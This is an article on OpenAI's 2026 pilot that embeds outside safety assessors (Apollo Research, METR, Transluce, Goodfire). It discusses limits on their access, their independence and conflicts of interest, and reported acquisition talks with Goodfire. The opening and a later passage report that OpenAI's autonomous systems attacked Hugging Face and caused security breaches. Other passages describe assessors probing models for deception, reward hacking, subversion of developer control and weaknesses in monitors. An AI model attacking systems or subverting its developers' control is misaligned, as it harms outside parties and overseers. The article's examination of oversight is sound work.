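In September 2026, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November, the company announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none of them could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

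Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as offering every assessor in the pilot some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the task. These include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Assessors work on site in a secure environment, and OpenAI has procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and imposing cool-off periods. (A cool-off period usually means a wait before someone can move between an assessor and the company it assesses.) OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is one of seven principles for outside assessors that Constantin (2026) reported in September in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

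The other terms vary, and the assessors' own accounts are the best source for them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They can read the unedited reasoning of a handful of models, at least one of them internal. They can also ask for more access, which OpenAI may grant or refuse, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

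Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers computing, devices and desks. OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends. It can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the report, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. That last restriction is severe, because a main argument for working inside a developer is that its internal models may be the dangerous ones. The OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee, which is outside management, will get the full report, including what is withheld from the public.

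In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control, whether training encourages this, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't use anything an employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

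METR, a nonprofit that measures AI models' abilities and risks, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR will set its own priorities, but it will be limited to that run and to the access the two have agreed on. They have also provisionally agreed on a second project, to test OpenAI's monitors.

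### What Goodfire will do

Goodfire will send interpretability researchers and use its own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, to help monitor, debug and align training runs. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the "primary audience" is its own researchers, who will use the findings to make its models safer. Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses. The passage does not include a team size, an end date, a list of claims to test or any mention of payment.

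Mowshowitz thinks this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", and is glad that OpenAI is getting the help. Both reactions seem right. An engineer who finds the cause of a fault and explains it to the people training the model may prevent more harm than one who writes a public report about it. But Goodfire's main role is to help OpenAI understand its own models, while the other three groups are there mainly to inform outsiders about the company, so OpenAI probably has three independent checks on it rather than four.

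A firm can sell both consulting and assessment, but accountants have a bad history of selling both to the same client. In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other services, mostly consulting. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. No such law covers AI assessors. If Goodfire helped repair a training run and later had to judge whether the resulting model was safe, it would be assessing its own work.

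It is not publicly known whether OpenAI is paying Goodfire. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), published before the pilot, OpenAI says its general policy is to offer payment to all outside assessors, though some decline it, and that payment never depends on the results. This policy protects an assessor from losing a fee over a bad finding, but it doesn't guarantee another contract.

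The contract excerpts that OpenAI published with that policy also show what a commercial firm could lose by working on closed models. An assessor may use its results for research and academic publication, but only non-commercially and with OpenAI's written approval of the publication. Anything the assessor learns from an unreleased model is confidential, and so are the terms of the contract. Apollo's and Transluce's right to describe their conditions is therefore an improvement on those older contracts.

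Goodfire's agreement may differ considerably from these excerpts, but a similar restriction would conflict with its business plan. Ho argues for an independent company because it can apply what it learns from one customer's model to the next. A non-commercial clause would let Goodfire publish those lessons but not build them into Silico.

### How much the rules restrict in practice

OpenAI has sometimes used its right of review lightly. METR (2025) reviewed the methods behind OpenAI's safety testing of its open-weight model gpt-oss, and reported that OpenAI's check before publication led to one material edit and no change in the conclusions. METR had compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to discuss how OpenAI followed up on one of METR's recommendations. It removed the comparison because OpenAI considers such drafts confidential, but could still tell readers about the cut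 and the reason for it.

Access has caused more trouble than editing. Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers now think it may be unable to reach a definite result.

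Narrow access would be a particular problem for an interpretability firm. If a developer supplied only the final version of a model, Goodfire could describe a fault but not trace when or why it appeared.

### The reported offer

OpenAI also discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, The Information reports. According to the report, Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, and OpenAI explored paying more than $5 billion for the startup.

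According to Mowshowitz's summary of The Information's report, Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. The talks, the price and the refusal all come from The Information's reporting, and the reason comes from a single sentence by Mowshowitz. "More valuable" could mean that Goodfire expected to do more good by working with many developers, or that its owners expected to make more money later. Mowshowitz leaves readers to draw their own conclusions about the motive.

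Whatever the motive, turning down $5 billion would have meant giving up a large return. If the February valuation of $1.25 billion included the new investment, the investors who put in $150 million bought 12% of the company. Less than a year later, at a price of $5 billion, that stake would have been worth $600 million. If Anthropic still held its shares, it would have received part of the price from its chief rival.

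A sale to OpenAI would probably have ended Goodfire's work with other large developers, since Google and Anthropic would be unlikely to let an OpenAI subsidiary inspect their unreleased models. Independent groups can make comparisons that no developer's own team can. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could also state that, except where noted, none of the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. Goodfire has published nothing comparable on closed models, but as an independent company it still could.

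### Money from one developer and access from another

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) uses Goodfire as an example of a gap in AEF-1. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organisations, wrote AEF-1 to set minimum conditions for independent assessments. It bars a company from controlling its assessor but doesn't expressly bar the company's competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still has a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow Goodfire to continue the assessment.

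Bak-Coleman adds that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Anthropic's investment has been public since April 2025, so OpenAI presumably knew about it when it chose Goodfire. It's also unclear whether the stake would help or hurt OpenAI, since Anthropic benefits as a shareholder when OpenAI is a satisfied Goodfire customer but benefits as a competitor when OpenAI looks careless. The competitive interest is surely much larger, but a minority investor has few ways to act on it.

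Medical guidelines handle such conflicts more strictly. Bak-Coleman cites rules from two American heart associations that let someone with ties to the maker of a competing drug join a panel's discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An equivalent rule would keep Goodfire close to its current role, letting it look for faults in OpenAI's models but leaving any verdict on their safety to someone else.

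OpenAI's own influence on Goodfire seems the greater worry. Bak-Coleman also criticizes AEF-1 for covering evaluators' current employment by the company but not pending job offers. An offer to buy the evaluating firm is much like a job offer to its entire staff. Even if these talks are over, Goodfire's owners know that OpenAI might make a higher offer or might not renew the work.

Such pressure can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose Goodfire carried out ten investigations, and five found a serious fault. If it published four of the five reassuring results but only two of the five faults, perhaps because OpenAI needed longer to fix the others, readers would see faults in a third of the reports instead of half. They can correct for this only if they know how many investigations took place, so Transluce's promise to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused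 is useful.

### What legal form secures

Unlike Transluce, which is a nonprofit, Goodfire is a public benefit corporation. In Delaware, where most venture-backed American companies incorporate, directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh its profits, its stated public benefit, and the interests of people it materially affects. Directors of an ordinary company can usually refuse to sell, but if they sell it for cash, they generally have to seek the best price. If Goodfire is a Delaware company, its directors could defend accepting less from a buyer that promised to keep publishing the research.

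The duty is hard for anyone else to enforce. Directors meet it if they are informed, have no personal stake in the decision and choose something that a person of sound judgement could approve. Only shareholders can sue over it, and in a private company they must together own at least 2% of the shares, about $25 million worth at Goodfire's February valuation. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit every two years, but it doesn't have to report to the public. A user harmed by a fault that Goodfire found and kept quiet about would have no claim under these rules. The rules also don't restrict which customers a company serves or what confidentiality terms it signs. Anthropic and OpenAI's main business are also public benefit corporations, so this legal form can hardly make an assessor independent of them.

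A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody at Transluce could have made a fortune from a $5 billion offer. But it still needs money. Bak-Coleman argues that donors to groups like Transluce often have ties to the AI industry, and that AEF-1 lets them hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Staff also move between AI developers and the groups that evaluate them. One researcher consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the safety report on its model GPT-4o, then later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the same model.

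A nonprofit also needs access from the developers it studies. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more thorough assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore be writing its first report while negotiating the terms of the second, which gives OpenAI some influence over Transluce even though it pays Transluce nothing.

Transluce's other safeguards are a published independence and transparency policy, a commitment to document its working conditions under AEF-1, and the terms it negotiated with OpenAI. None of these requires nonprofit status. Goodfire could publish its agreement with OpenAI, say what it is paid, list the access it requested and send an uncensored copy of its findings to the same board committee. Refusing payment would be much harder for Goodfire, because large developers are among the customers it most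 needs.
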